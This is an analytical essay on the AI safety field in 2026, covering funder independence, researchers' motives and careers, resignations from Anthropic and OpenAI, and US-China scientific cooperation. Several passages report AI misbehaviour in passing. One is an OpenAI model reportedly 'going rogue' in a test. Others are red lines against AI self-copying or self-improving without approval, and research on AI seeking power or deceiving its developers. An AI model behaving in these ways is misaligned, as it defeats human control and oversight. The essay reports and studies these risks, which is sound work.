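
Criticising a funder may be riskier than criticising a company, particularly when one funder pays for most of the field. The public complaint about SFF shows that people do criticise funders, but the recommender who backed it up said they had agreed, at SFF's suggestion, to wait until September before writing about the most worrying part of the process. One reader thought the critic should have sent a private note. SFF's withdrawal of Wentworth's grant may also make other applicants more careful about what they say in public, whatever one thinks of his statements.

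Four investors in Anthropic's first big investment round, announced in 2021, have since been among the main funders of AI safety research: Tallinn, who led the round, Moskovitz, Eric Schmidt and the foundation now known as Macroscopic. Moskovitz's fortune began with Facebook and Tallinn made his first one at Skype, so The Next Web goes too far when it argues that the money comes from a handful of AI companies, whether through founders, employees or company budgets. Some of the four investors may have sold or given away their shares, and Berger told Semafor, "We're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation." Still, a researcher who wants to criticise Anthropic can turn to few large funders that have never had a financial interest in it.

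Funders have tried several safeguards against favouritism. Coefficient and Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, now invest in some for-profit AI and biosecurity companies. On Coefficient's own forecast, the sum invested will reach several hundred million dollars by late 2027. By default, the two organisations donate the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation, so that Coefficient doesn't profit when it funds policy work that affects these companies. This removes a financial motive for favouritism but doesn't address the friendships and marriages between funders, grantees and company staff.

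The Astralis Foundation, which has British and Swedish branches, refuses money from major AI companies and their employees, and from governments and political parties active in AI policy. It has well over a dozen donors, none of whom dominates. Between January and August 2026 it raised more than $60 million, and it hoped to reach about $100 million by the end of the year, so a funder can have strict rules and still raise large sums. But the rules will exclude it from any boom in giving by Anthropic's staff.

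A grantee can also protect itself by finding several funders. In *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026), the group credits its mix of funders with helping it stay independent and survive changes in the funding climate. It names Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences, SFF, the AI Safety Fund and Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, but doesn't say how much each gave. SFF's recommendation for 2025 came to about 3% of the total, and most of that depended on matching donations. Grants from the AI Safety Fund averaged around half a million dollars. One or two of the other three funders must have provided most of the $30 million, so FAR.AI could lose both SFF and the AI Safety Fund without much damage to its budget.

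## Mission-driven researchers and their careers

A mission-driven researcher chooses problems and employers mainly for their expected effect on a social goal, in this case the safety of AI. Because this definition depends on a person's reasons, a job title or list of publications cannot show whether someone fits it. It helps to ask whether the researcher would take a duller job at half the pay if they became convinced it would do more to make AI safe.

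### Who fits the definition

A safety engineer at a frontier company may earn several times what a university would pay. This isn't evidence against being mission-driven, because the company uses the same pay scale whether or not its engineers worry about AI. Job changes are better evidence of motivation. Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in late August 2026 to join METR. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) argues that AI companies are on course to impose an unprecedented risk on society and that outsiders need to be able to check on them. By his own account, he is a clear case of a mission-driven researcher, but until he resigned, it would have been hard to distinguish him from a colleague in the same job who cared only about the salary.

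Under Harding and Kirk-Giannini's definition, a project on why image-recognition systems fail belongs to AI safety if it aims to reduce harm, even if the professor running it never uses the term. The professor may have chosen the project because the mathematics is interesting, and might drop it next year for a more interesting problem. Researchers like this probably wrote a large share of the papers in the Georgetown count, so most authors in the field may not be mission-driven.

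A student who takes up alignment because grants and jobs are available is not initially mission-driven. This need not concern funders, since a correct result is equally useful whoever finds it. The student's motivation matters more when funding moves to other fields, or when the student finds something an employer would rather not publish. By then, some students who came for the stipend will have read enough to become worried about AI risk.

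The oddest case is Jacob Coxon, who was never an AI safety researcher but resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 because he feared that AI companies were "gambling with our lives". He had spent three years making models more capable by working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous body of text. He describes many colleagues at Anthropic as mission-driven in their own way, because they understand the danger but build the technology anyway, trusting nobody else to do it responsibly. Even if they are wrong about that and are making things worse, they still count as mission-driven, since the definition depends on what people are trying to achieve and not on whether they succeed.

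### What researchers say about their motives

Researchers usually describe mixed motives for their work. Joe Carlsmith spent almost seven years at Open Philanthropy studying how soon powerful AI might arrive and how badly it might go. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) values the "direct path from research to concrete impact" that he had there. He also says the job gave him a better version of the philosophical career he had wanted as a graduate student, with fewer academic constraints and more time to work out what he thought. He may not know which reason mattered most, and a grantmaker could not tell from his application.

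Researchers can also misjudge their own motives. Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped to create deep learning, admits that he played down colleagues' warnings for a long time because he needed to believe that his life's work was harmless. In *Bengio: ‘If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies’*, Bengio (2026) calls this motivated reasoning and says it ended when ChatGPT came out. His account is useful because he had nothing obvious to gain from it, and because a researcher at an AI company today could be making the same mistake in good faith.

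Fear of AI doesn't by itself make a researcher mission-driven. In a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers by the research group AI Impacts, the typical respondent put the chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe at 5%. The figure rose to 10% when the question was specifically about losing control of advanced systems (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). Most of these respondents were presumably doing ordinary machine learning and carried on with it.

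As the field gets richer, saying that you are concerned about AI safety becomes weaker evidence that you are. Someone applying for a paid fellowship in 2026 has good reason to express concern eloquently whether or not they feel it. Benton vouches for his former manager Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, by pointing out that Hubinger had worked on the problem for almost a decade, since before language models made anyone rich.

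### From a first course to a first job

Many newcomers begin with an introductory course, such as those run by BlueDot Impact, founded in 2022. Participants read about AI risk and discuss it in small groups. University students may join a local group instead, or do both. Anyone who finds the subject dull at this stage can leave having spent only a few evenings on it.

The next step takes more skill. ARENA, for example, teaches programmers the engineering they need for alignment experiments. The step after that is a mentored fellowship such as MATS, which gives fellows a project to show employers and, perhaps more importantly, someone who can vouch for them. Recruiters in this field like to hire people they already know, so a mentor's recommendation can help a candidate they haven't met.

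Fellowships are now very hard to get into. Transformer found that the admission rate at MATS was nearly as low as Harvard's, which has recently been about 4% for undergraduates. SPAR rejects around nine in ten applicants.

These acceptance rates make the field look more closed than it is, because the same people apply to many programmes. Suppose the same 1,000 people apply to ten programmes with 50 places each. Each programme accepts 5% of its applicants, but there are 500 places altogether, so half of the applicants get in somewhere if nobody takes two places. Calculating the real chance of entering the field requires knowing how many different people applied.

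Someone who has finished a fellowship, or failed to get one, may next ask for a small grant to pay for a project or for a few months of study. The main options in late 2026, according to Manifund, were these:

| Grant | Amount | Application | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| BlueDot rapid grant | up to $20,000 | about 15 minutes | 5 days on average |
| BlueDot career transition grant | up to $200,000, generally from $20,000 | 45 minutes | 12 days on average |
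| BlueDot seed grant, for new projects | $20,000–$200,000 over 6–12 months | about 45 minutes | about 4 weeks |
| Transformative AI Fund | typically $10,000–$150,000 | online form | 6–8 weeks, longer at busy times |
| GTR AI Safety Fund (Berlin) | not published | 1–3 pages and a CV | first response within 21 days (target) |
| Halcyon Futures career transition grant | up to $500,000 | by email | not published |

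By 1 November 2026 BlueDot had made 1,276 grants totalling $9.15 million, excluding its seed grants. Only 27, worth $12,012 in total, date from before 2026. The other 1,249 average about $7,300. At least 819 of the grants, or 64%, must have been smaller than $20,000, because $9.15 million would pay for at most 457 grants of that size. Most recipients therefore got help with a project, an event or a trip, and only a minority can have got enough to live on while they changed careers.

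BlueDot made about four grants a day in 2026, counting weekends. By the autumn it had around 20 staff, up from six half a year earlier. Two of them are "Talent Investors", and nobody has "grants" in their job title. Quick review seems sensible for a $2,000 grant, since a careful review could cost as much as the grant and occasional waste does little harm. It is harder to defend for a $200,000 award, which a stranger can win in under two weeks with a 45-minute form. But applicants are usually deciding whether to quit their jobs, and they may take another job if a funder takes half a year to answer.

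Individuals used to have more alternatives to BlueDot. The Long-Term Future Fund made between 100 and 200 grants a year until 2024, most of them small, but only 20 in 2025. It closed in August 2026, and its outgoing managers blamed the closure partly on institutional friction over grants to individuals. Its successor, the Transformative AI Fund, had published none of its own grants by November. Coefficient Giving passed its programme for career changers to BlueDot in September, along with money to support it, and the Future of Life Institute paused its doctoral fellowships. A newcomer may now take BlueDot's course, live on a BlueDot grant and work at the campus that BlueDot is building for more than 200 people in San Francisco. If BlueDot misjudges someone early on, that person now has fewer other organisations to apply to.

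Research grants are not much easier to win than fellowships. The first round of the Corrigibility Research Fund, which supports work on AI systems that accept correction from people, gave $132,000 to eight of more than 100 applicants. Another new scheme, grantmaking.ai, funded 33 of 581 applications, or just under 6%, with an average grant of about $30,000. Its reviewers had endorsed 91 applications, so well over half of those got nothing.

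### Pay

A doctoral student in computer science earns roughly a fifth of OpenAI's median technical salary.

Outside AI companies, salaries vary widely. Schmidt Sciences has advertised 2027 fellowships at its AI institute at $160,000. The small company that runs the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grant rounds was offering $250,000 to $350,000 for engineers and $100,000 to $150,000 for a product manager. Even organisations with a charitable purpose pay high salaries for skills that AI companies also want, and much less for other skills.

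Frontier companies pay employees partly in shares, which become theirs after a qualifying period, while charities have no shares to offer. According to Nolan, Anthropic was reportedly planning a stock-market listing at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion. Someone who moves from Anthropic to a non-profit before the listing could lose far more in shares than in salary.

Low pay filters out people who are in it for the money, but also mission-driven people with children, debts or no savings, and there is no reason to think that they would do worse research. Raising pay, as Coefficient encourages its grantees to do, attracts both groups. Employers can then no longer treat an application as a sign of commitment and have to look for other evidence, such as what the applicant worked on before AI safety jobs paid well.

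### Who is left out

Transformer describes a field concentrated in London and the San Francisco Bay Area. BlueDot moved its headquarters to San Francisco in 2026, and all 15 jobs the OpenAI Foundation was advertising that autumn were there. AI Forge accepts only universities in the United States. A $5 million fund set up by Mercor, a company that supplies training data, takes applicants from the United States and Britain but pays the researcher's institution, so independent researchers can't apply.

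Visa requirements add to the disadvantage of living far away. BlueDot runs an Incubator Week in San Francisco that pays all expenses and offers up to $200,000 to people whose pitch it backs. Applications for the session starting on 16 November 2026 closed on 11 November. A founder in Nairobi or Hanoi who applied on the last day and needed a US visa would have had five days to be accepted, get a consular appointment and fly. BlueDot surely didn't mean to exclude such founders, but a funder who believes that every month counts will set short deadlines, which favour people who already live nearby or don't need a visa.

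Language is a less visible barrier. The forums where alignment researchers meet are in English, and someone who reads technical English well may still struggle to write the quick, informal posts that get newcomers noticed.

Some funders are trying to make AI safety careers less dependent on location. The GTR fund takes applicants from anywhere and at any career stage. The Astralis Foundation pays for AI safety work in Asia, including a centre in Singapore. BlueDot and the start-up investor Entrepreneurs First announced a founders' programme in October whose first week is a remote challenge. These efforts don't help much with later career steps, because the jobs are still in two or three cities.

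MATS is for people early in their careers, and a summer fellowship is an awkward fit for older candidates, such as a 45-year-old who runs a security team and has a mortgage. Halcyon offers up to $500,000, which is closer to what such a person would lose by switching, and says it has supported 200 career transitions. But the only way it gives to apply is by email, so candidates must already know about Halcyon and have a persuasive reason to write.

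Research training also leaves out the people who run organisations, manage budgets and hire staff. Kairos concluded in 2026 that the field was shorter of these people than of researchers. Yet researchers can advance through most of the steps described here by producing a good experiment, and operations managers have no comparable work to show.

### What programmes know about their graduates

Programmes often report how many of their graduates now work in AI safety. Readers can interpret that number only if they know how many graduates there were and how many of them the programme traced. Kairos, for instance, reports about 80 people in full-time jobs but gives no percentage. Halcyon also gives only a count, of 200 transitions it "supported", which could mean that it paid a year's salary or made an introduction.

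The response rate matters as much as the total. If a programme surveys its 200 graduates and 100 reply, 80 of whom work on AI safety, it can truthfully report that 80% of respondents work in the field. The true share of graduates is 40% if none of the other 100 do, and 90% if all of them do. Graduates who went into other fields are probably less keen to answer, so the true share is more likely to be below 80% than above it. Kairos avoided this problem by looking up people's jobs instead of asking them, although that method misses anyone without a public profile.

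Money raised is an even rougher measure. BlueDot reports that the 50 people who attended its past incubator weeks went on to raise more than $10 million from outside. That averages more than $200,000 per person, but one or two big successes could account for most of it. Raising money also shows only that a founder can persuade investors.

Even a perfect survey of every graduate would not show what they would have done without the fellowship. A fellowship that accepts one applicant in twenty-five picks the most able and determined people it can find, so most of them might still be working on AI safety two years later even if the ten-week programme had no effect on them.

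Applicants who narrowly missed a place offer a fairer comparison. Suppose reviewers score every applicant out of 100 and accept those with 70 or more. Two years later, 80% of all graduates work in the field. So do 30 of the 50 people accepted with 70 or 71 points (60%) and 23 of the 50 rejected with 68 or 69 (46%). Reviewers can't reliably tell a 69 from a 70, so the two groups should have been much alike at the start, and the programme's effect on people near the line is about 14 percentage points. That is a respectable effect, but much smaller than the 80% figure might suggest.

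The groups in this example are too small to settle the matter. The standard error of the difference between two shares *p*₁ and *p*₂, in groups of *n*₁ and *n*₂ people, is

√( *p*₁(1 − *p*₁) ÷ *n*₁ + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂) ÷ *n*₂ )

which here comes to just under 10 points. A 95% confidence interval, about two standard errors either way, runs from −5 to +33 points, so the programme might have done nothing. With 400 people in each group and the same shares, the interval would shrink to between 7 and 21 points. A programme as large as SPAR could reach that size by pooling several rounds. A small one would need many years, by which time it would probably have changed what it teaches.

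Even with large numbers, the comparison measures only the effect on borderline applicants. It provides little evidence about the strongest applicants, who might gain more from a mentor or might not need one. It can also understate the value of fellowships as a whole. If the people who narrowly missed MATS went to another fellowship instead, the gap would be small, even though closing every fellowship at once could do great damage. When jobs are scarce, the comparison can overstate the effect. If METR has one vacancy and a MATS graduate beats a near-miss candidate to it, the comparison shows a gain of one researcher, but METR would have filled the job anyway. The share of people working in the field also doesn't measure the quality of their work.

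### The resignations of 2026

Many mission-driven researchers face their hardest career decision later, when they must choose whether to take or keep a job at a frontier AI company.

Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic on social media in early September 2026, and within days the post had more than 115 million views. He complained that many staff at OpenAI had not taken in what was at stake. He thought people at Anthropic understood it well and had accepted a race that no private company should be running. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that Coxon had been at Anthropic for only four months and left two months before any of his shares would have vested. He kept his shares in OpenAI, which he criticised just as sharply. He also told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to keep ahead of competitors, but he expected that it would, because a company under pressure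 to race has to cut corners.

David Robinson spent three and a half years at OpenAI and led the safety reports for 12 launches (The News International, *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*, 2026). In *The Atlantic* on 3 October, he explained that he had left because OpenAI had "thrived by trial and error", a method that he argued becomes more dangerous as errors become more serious. He cited the company's failure to stop its own AI from going rogue during a test. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports his view that AI companies should learn from nuclear power stations, which rely on slow planning and layers of backup so that one person's mistake can't cause a disaster.

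Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026) quotes Robinson calling his colleagues smart and hard-working, but he objected to the pace. He told a radio interviewer that the culture at OpenAI was "broken" (Simon, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*). OpenAI replied that it was tightening security around research and testing, working more with outside testers and making sure that its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage.

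Five days after Robinson's essay, Bengio published his appeal to researchers at the frontier companies, some of whom he had trained. He told them it was time to leave if they truly put safety first.

In their replies to Coxon, people who stayed at Anthropic agreed with him about the danger. Hubinger wrote that "Jacob is correct here" and put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%. He added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, who leads a team at Anthropic that works on overseeing models, wrote in a personal capacity that senior employees were more worried than junior ones. He said that the companies carry on because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. People who leave and people who stay can therefore hold nearly the same view of the risk but disagree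 about what one person should do about it.

### Access and influence

The best reason to work inside a frontier company is access. Insiders can study the newest models before anyone else and, as Bengio concedes, know things the public doesn't. Outsiders lack that knowledge, and Benton says a company could lose control of its systems without the public ever finding out.

Access varies by job, though, and some employees told Transformer that they had little more than academics do. Company reviews of publications also affect what insiders study. One former OpenAI employee said that researchers avoid projects if they doubt they can publish the results. A former researcher there described "a much, much lower bar" for claims about how good AI will be than for claims about its downsides. Unpublished findings can still make the company's own models safer, but they don't help other companies or regulators.

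Insiders may also influence what their company does. In the week of Robinson's essay, OpenAI cancelled the launch of a new version of its Astra model after it failed internal safety tests that employees had written. Bengio doesn't deny that such work happens, but he argues that it isn't slowing the race enough, partly because it sometimes conflicts with the companies' main goal of releasing the next model.

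### Who would take the job instead

Benton says many safety researchers at AI companies feel trapped, because less conscientious people will take their places if they stop, and they may be taking part in something terrible if they continue. The worry about replacements is the most common defence of staying. It is weaker than it seems, because if the company can easily replace a researcher with someone equally good, it makes little difference whether that researcher stays or leaves. The defence works best for people who are both hard to replace and much more careful than their likely replacements.

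The same reasoning applies to the harm. A pretraining researcher whom the company can replace in a month speeds up AI development by about a month's work at most. A brilliant one may speed it up a good deal, and so has a stronger reason to leave. Advice to leave is therefore much easier to give to Coxon, who worked on capabilities, than to Hubinger, who works on alignment.

All of this assumes people leave one at a time. If a third of a company's safety researchers resigned together, the company could not quickly replace them from a field of perhaps a thousand people. It might then slow down, or go ahead with fewer safeguards. Bengio's appeal makes most sense as an attempt to get many people to move at once, because a company can easily cope with a single resignation.

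Where departing researchers go also matters. Jan Leike, who helped to lead OpenAI's work on aligning superintelligence, resigned in May 2024, complaining that safety had taken second place to products, and joined Anthropic the same month. That strengthened one frontier company at another's expense. Benton's move to METR took him outside the industry, though the work there still depends on companies giving evaluators access. Bengio suggests his own non-profit, LawZero, which is hiring and to which Canada and Germany have promised more than $200 million. He can therefore offer researchers somewhere to go, but he also benefits if they come, which is a reason to examine his argument closely but not to dismiss it.

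Researchers also move from funders to AI companies. Carlsmith left Open Philanthropy for Anthropic in November 2025 to help design the character of its Claude models and the document that sets out how they should behave. He had written long reports on how AI systems might seek power or deceive their developers, so he almost certainly understood the risk. His new work is hard to do from outside the company, since no non-profit decides how Claude should behave.

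### Money, credibility and speed

Highly paid staff can donate more, and Anthropic's employees could fund a lot of research elsewhere by giving away even a modest part of their shares. But shares also give employees a reason to think well of the company. Coxon told Mills that he no longer had anything to gain from raising Anthropic's valuation. Until 2024, OpenAI put explicit pressure on departing staff by having them sign agreements under which they could lose shares they had already earned if they criticised the company. It dropped these terms after journalists revealed them. An employee of a tobacco company could also argue for staying "to donate more", and someone who makes this argument at an AI company should consider whether they would accept it from a colleague there.

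Critics of staying also say that respected safety researchers make a company look responsible, which may reassure regulators and new recruits. But it is hard to see how Hubinger's public statement reassures anyone, and a company that lets its staff say such things is plainly not hiding the danger. In Transformer's more cynical reading, company leaders warn that AI could be catastrophic and then present themselves as the good people who must build it first, so an employee's frank warning can fit the sales pitch. Both readings fit the facts, and no one has measured how much credibility a safety team lends a company.

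Safety work can also speed up development by making models easier to sell, as human feedback probably did. Nolan reports that company executives deny any inherent conflict between safety and capability, because more powerful models also seem better at doing what users intend most of the time. They concede that the consequences can be more severe when such a model goes wrong. If the executives are right, much alignment work inside a company is also product development. A mission-driven researcher there has to ask whether the safety gained justifies speeding up development. The answer will be different for a method that makes a chatbot more obedient than for one that detects when it is lying.

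Some people would leave even if they thought that staying did more good, because they don't want to help build something that might kill everyone, whatever their replacement would do. A doctor might similarly refuse to assist at an execution that will go ahead regardless. This reasoning fits poorly with the idea of a mission-driven researcher, who is supposed to choose jobs by their expected effects. Bengio appeals to both kinds of reason. He argues that safety teams aren't slowing the race, and he also asks researchers whether they want to be "part of an effort" that may endanger humanity, which could persuade even those who reject his first argument.

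### Leaving loudly, or staying and speaking

A resignation can do good just by drawing attention. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #81* that public attention to AI risk surged in the days after Coxon's post. They add that the heads of frontier companies also drew attention by calling for a slowdown at the time, so nobody can say how much of the surge Coxon caused. People listened to him because he had worked at Anthropic. He could not have written the post without first spending three years making models more capable, and he cannot repeat the resignation.

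If worried people keep leaving, the companies may end up with staff who worry less. Marks's remark about senior employees suggests that this hadn't happened at the top by September 2026, though he has stayed himself and may not be a neutral judge. Coxon thought the mood among those who stayed was closer to fatalism. He told *Time*, in a passage Bengio quotes, that they had accepted the race as a fact and were trying to make their own work as safe as possible.

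Coxon's advice was milder than Bengio's. He asked researchers at the companies whether they should just keep working or "take this moment to call for different conditions", which they can do without resigning. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier companies had already signed a letter calling for tools to slow automated AI development. Benton thinks such tools are technically possible, but sees a lack of political will and of legal protection for companies that agree to slow down together. Such an agreement could currently expose them to antitrust claims.

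## Scientific cooperation between rival countries

An agreement among American AI companies to slow down would not bind their Chinese competitors. This is one reason many AI safety researchers want American and Chinese scientists to work together. Others fear that joint research would help a rival catch up. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) looks for kinds of research where this risk is low.

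Cooperation can mean either coordination or collaboration. In coordination, the parties acknowledge a shared view or agree on common goals, then pursue them separately. In collaboration, they do the work jointly. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, ministers from 27 countries and the European Union declared a shared intention to develop and use AI for good. This was coordination, because the statement set up no joint work. Later that year, the British and American safety institutes collaborated by testing OpenAI's o1 model together.

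Neither example involves rivals, because China didn't sign the Seoul statement, and Britain and the United States are allies. A better example is from November 2024, when Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Each country made a commitment about its own forces, but neither got a way to check the other's compliance.

### What nuclear rivals shared

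In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to hold no underground nuclear test larger than 150 kilotons, about ten times the size of the Hiroshima bomb. American officials later suspected the Soviets of cheating. They estimated the size of Soviet explosions from distant seismometers, and their estimates depended on the rock the seismic waves had passed through.

In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, American scientists took their instruments to the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan, and Soviet scientists took theirs to Nevada. The Americans put a cable in a hole close to the bomb and calculated the size of the explosion from how fast the shock wave crushed the cable. Both sides could then compare that figure with the seismic readings. The 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty came into force in 1990, with new rules on verification. Private scientists had helped make this cooperation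 possible. In 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, had agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to set up seismometers near the two countries' test sites.

In the early 1960s, the United States also shared the basic design of permissive action links with the Soviet Union, without asking for anything in return. These locks prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorisation. An accidental Soviet launch could have killed millions of Americans, so the United States gained from better Soviet locks. Bucknall and colleagues add that sharing the design also depended on the early locks being simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked.

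Rivals also cooperate to reduce the risk of war and to share costs. The Open Skies Treaty reduced the danger of a war by miscalculation by letting its members fly unarmed aircraft over one another's territory. The country being overflown could inspect the aircraft first, and the treaty limited how much detail the cameras could record. The United States left the treaty in 2020 and Russia followed in 2021. To share costs, the United States and Russia jointly run the International Space Station, and several rival powers are building the ITER fusion reactor together.

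### The argument for cooperating on AI safety

Applied to AI, the case for cooperation has four premises:

1. An AI accident or attack that begins in one country can harm others.
2. No country can prevent this by making only its own systems safe.
3. Some safety research works better, or wins more trust, when rivals do it together.
4. Rivals can do that research without giving away more than they gain.

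The first premise is the easiest to accept. A virus that someone designed with the help of a Chinese AI model could reach Chicago within days, and a program that copies itself between computers isn't confined to one country.

The second is more doubtful. A country far enough ahead might use its own AI to defend itself against whatever its rivals built. But it would need defences against every kind of attack and would have to stay ahead.

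Much safety research does not meet the third premise. If American scientists find a better way to stop a model from deceiving its users, they can publish it for Chinese engineers to read. Methods for checking an agreement do meet it, because the Chinese government would have little reason to trust an American device for inspecting Chinese data centres, however well it worked, unless Chinese engineers had helped to design it. The same was true of the cable and the earthquake recorders.

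Most of the quarrel is about the fourth premise. Bucknall and colleagues divide the possible costs into four.

Joint safety research might also make AI more capable everywhere, as work on human feedback did. A country that wanted those gains for itself would regret sharing the research, and some people would rather nobody had them.

Scientific cooperation might help the rival more. If one country is two years ahead, its scientists have more to teach than to learn, and even a balanced exchange of papers may narrow the gap. Only the leading country faces this disadvantage, so the two countries can view the same project quite differently.

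Cooperation might also expose secrets that have nothing to do with AI. To estimate how much damage an AI system could do to a country's power grid, researchers need to know where the grid is weak.

Finally, a partner might use its access for sabotage. It could hide a backdoor in software that both sides rely on, or use computers lent for safety experiments to build something harmful.

### Which research is safest to share

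Bucknall and colleagues applied these four risks to four areas of research:

| Area | More capable AI everywhere | More help to the rival | Exposed secrets | Openings for sabotage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | minimal | minimal | minimal to moderate | minimal to moderate |
| Shared protocols | minimal | minimal | minimal | minimal |
| Infrastructure | minimal to moderate | minimal to moderate | moderate | moderate |
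| Evaluations | minimal to moderate | minimal to moderate | moderate | minimal to moderate |

Verification here means checking an existing claim. If a company stated that it had trained a model on certain data, or had used no more than a certain amount of computing, a verification method would show whether this was true. An evaluation, however, produces new information about a model. Verification therefore rarely makes AI more capable, and the parties can decide beforehand what they will reveal, as the parties to Open Skies did with the cameras.

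The remaining risks come from the checking itself. An inspector who counts the chips in a data centre will also see its security system. A partner that helps write the checking software could build in a flaw and use it to fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the software in public and paying outsiders to find flaws. Some proposed devices would also monitor a chip without needing any information about it. But most of these methods are at an early stage, and formal proofs that a program meets its specification do not yet work for large language models in open-ended use.

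Protocols are written procedures, such as how a company should assess a dangerous model or what it should report after an accident. They are the best suited to cooperation between rivals because they mostly record what is already widely known, and the partners never need access to each other's systems. Political misuse is a bigger danger than espionage, since governments and companies have long used international standards to favour their own industries. Chinese companies have done this in telecommunications, though Bucknall and colleagues regard such misuse as the exception.

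Infrastructure includes shared computers and software for experiments. A large cluster of chips for safety research would let academics study models they could not otherwise afford to run, but it would work equally well for training a weapon system.

The ratings are the judgement of 22 specialists, given without numbers or a test. None lists an affiliation with a Chinese institution. Two worked at the Safe AI Forum, which organises meetings between Western and Chinese scientists, so they had a professional interest in finding work those scientists could do together.

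A more serious limitation is that the ratings leave out benefits. Protocols are safe to share largely because they contain little that is new, and a project that achieved nothing would be rated safest. The case for cooperating on verification is stronger, because joint work there produces trust that neither side could produce alone. Bucknall and colleagues claim only to have identified the less risky areas for cooperation, not the best ones.

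### Two joint tests compared

Evaluation projects carry very different risks. Suppose a British and a Chinese institute want to test an AI agent, a system that can plan and use tools, in English and Mandarin. They have it answer customer service calls with access to a file of invented customers, then test whether a caller can persuade it to reveal a customer's address.

The results would not make AI much more capable, although a developer might use them to fix a product. The institutes might learn from each other how to get the best performance out of an agent, but they could limit this by agreeing to use only published techniques. The customer file contains no secrets because the customers are fictional. The risk of sabotage depends largely on the arrangements. If each institute runs a publicly available model on its own computers, neither needs access to the other's systems. Both would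 learn something they could not easily learn alone. For example, a British team is unlikely to notice that a polite refusal in Mandarin has revealed part of an address.

Suppose the same two institutes want to test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. A good test of dangerous knowledge also lets anyone who wants a dangerous model measure their progress, even though the score itself would not improve the model. Testers need to know the most that a model can do, so the institutes would exchange methods for drawing out its full abilities, and the side with the weaker methods would gain more.

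The biggest problem with joint testing is protecting secrets. The tests need questions about the steps at which amateurs fail, and the correct answers amount to a partial guide to those steps. The choice of questions would also show each government what the other fears and perhaps where its defences are weak. Since ordinary models refuse to answer such questions, the testers might need a version without safeguards, which a partner could copy.

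A more limited project might be possible, in which the institutes share a testing protocol but keep their own questions secret. They could agree on how many questions to ask, how to compare the model with human experts and what score should cause alarm. However, neither side could tell whether the other's questions were hard enough. Bucknall and colleagues mention early work on secure computing environments that can run a test without revealing its data, which might eventually solve this problem.

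The comparison is awkward for supporters of cooperation because it shows that cooperation is easiest where the two countries need it least. Leaked addresses are mostly a national problem, while a pandemic is the kind of shared danger that makes the first premise true.

### Papers with Chinese and American authors

American and Chinese researchers write more AI papers together than researchers from any other two countries. In AI safety, China overtook Britain in 2017 as the most common country for American researchers' foreign co-authors, and it stayed first in every later year that Bucknall and colleagues could count. However, most American papers on AI safety have no foreign author.

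This trend is less impressive than it sounds, for two reasons. First, China has many more AI researchers than Britain. In ETO's count for 2019 to 2024, Chinese organisations produced 2.7 times as many safety articles as British ones, so Americans with no preference would probably still work with Chinese partners more often. Second, the co-authorship figures stop before 2023 because the data for later years were incomplete, so they cover almost none of the period since ChatGPT appeared or since the United States restricted sales of advanced chips to China in October 2022.

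A joint paper may also involve less contact between countries than it appears to. If a Chinese doctoral student moves from Beijing to Berkeley and finishes a paper with an old supervisor, the paper counts as an international collaboration. Researchers can still share knowledge and maintain trust through such ties, which depend on people being able to travel.

Companies have cooperated too. Microsoft opened a research laboratory in Beijing in 1998, and in 2015 a team there led by Kaiming He published deep residual networks, which let engineers train networks with far more layers than before and advanced deep learning worldwide. The laboratory's first head, Kai-Fu Lee, later founded the Chinese AI company 01.AI. Supporters of open research can cite the laboratory as proof that both countries gained, though its critics can answer that American money trained a competitor.

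### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings, are the closest thing AI has to the Pugwash conferences. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* makes this comparison. Noema's publisher, the Berggruen Institute, helped host one of the meetings, so the comparison doesn't come from an outsider.

The scientists attend as individuals, in what diplomats call a track-two dialogue. *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, a page on FAR.AI's website, lists who signed the statements. Andrew Yao, a Tsinghua University dean who won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, signed the first three. Geoffrey Hinton, who won both the Turing Award and a Nobel Prize, signed the second and third. Yoshua Bengio is also a regular participant.

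IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* describes four meetings. At the first, in Oxford in 2023, scientists called for global action on AI safety. In Beijing in March 2024, they proposed red lines that no AI system should cross, such as copying or improving itself without human approval, or helping people to build weapons of mass destruction. In Venice that September, they called AI safety a "global public good". The fourth meeting, in Shanghai from 22 to 25 July 2025, concentrated on misalignment.

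The Venice meeting was the most specific about research. The participants asked governments to prepare for AI emergencies and singled out verification as something scientists from both sides could work on. Bucknall and colleagues cite that discussion as evidence of demand for such work.

The Safe AI Forum, then a project of FAR.AI, hosted the Venice meeting with the Berggruen Institute, according to *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks*. FAR.AI is funded by Western sources, including Coefficient Giving and Schmidt Sciences. A Chinese official could reasonably ask whether the dialogues reflect Western donors' priorities. However, the Soviet government let its participants attend Pugwash even though their host was a Canadian-born American industrialist.

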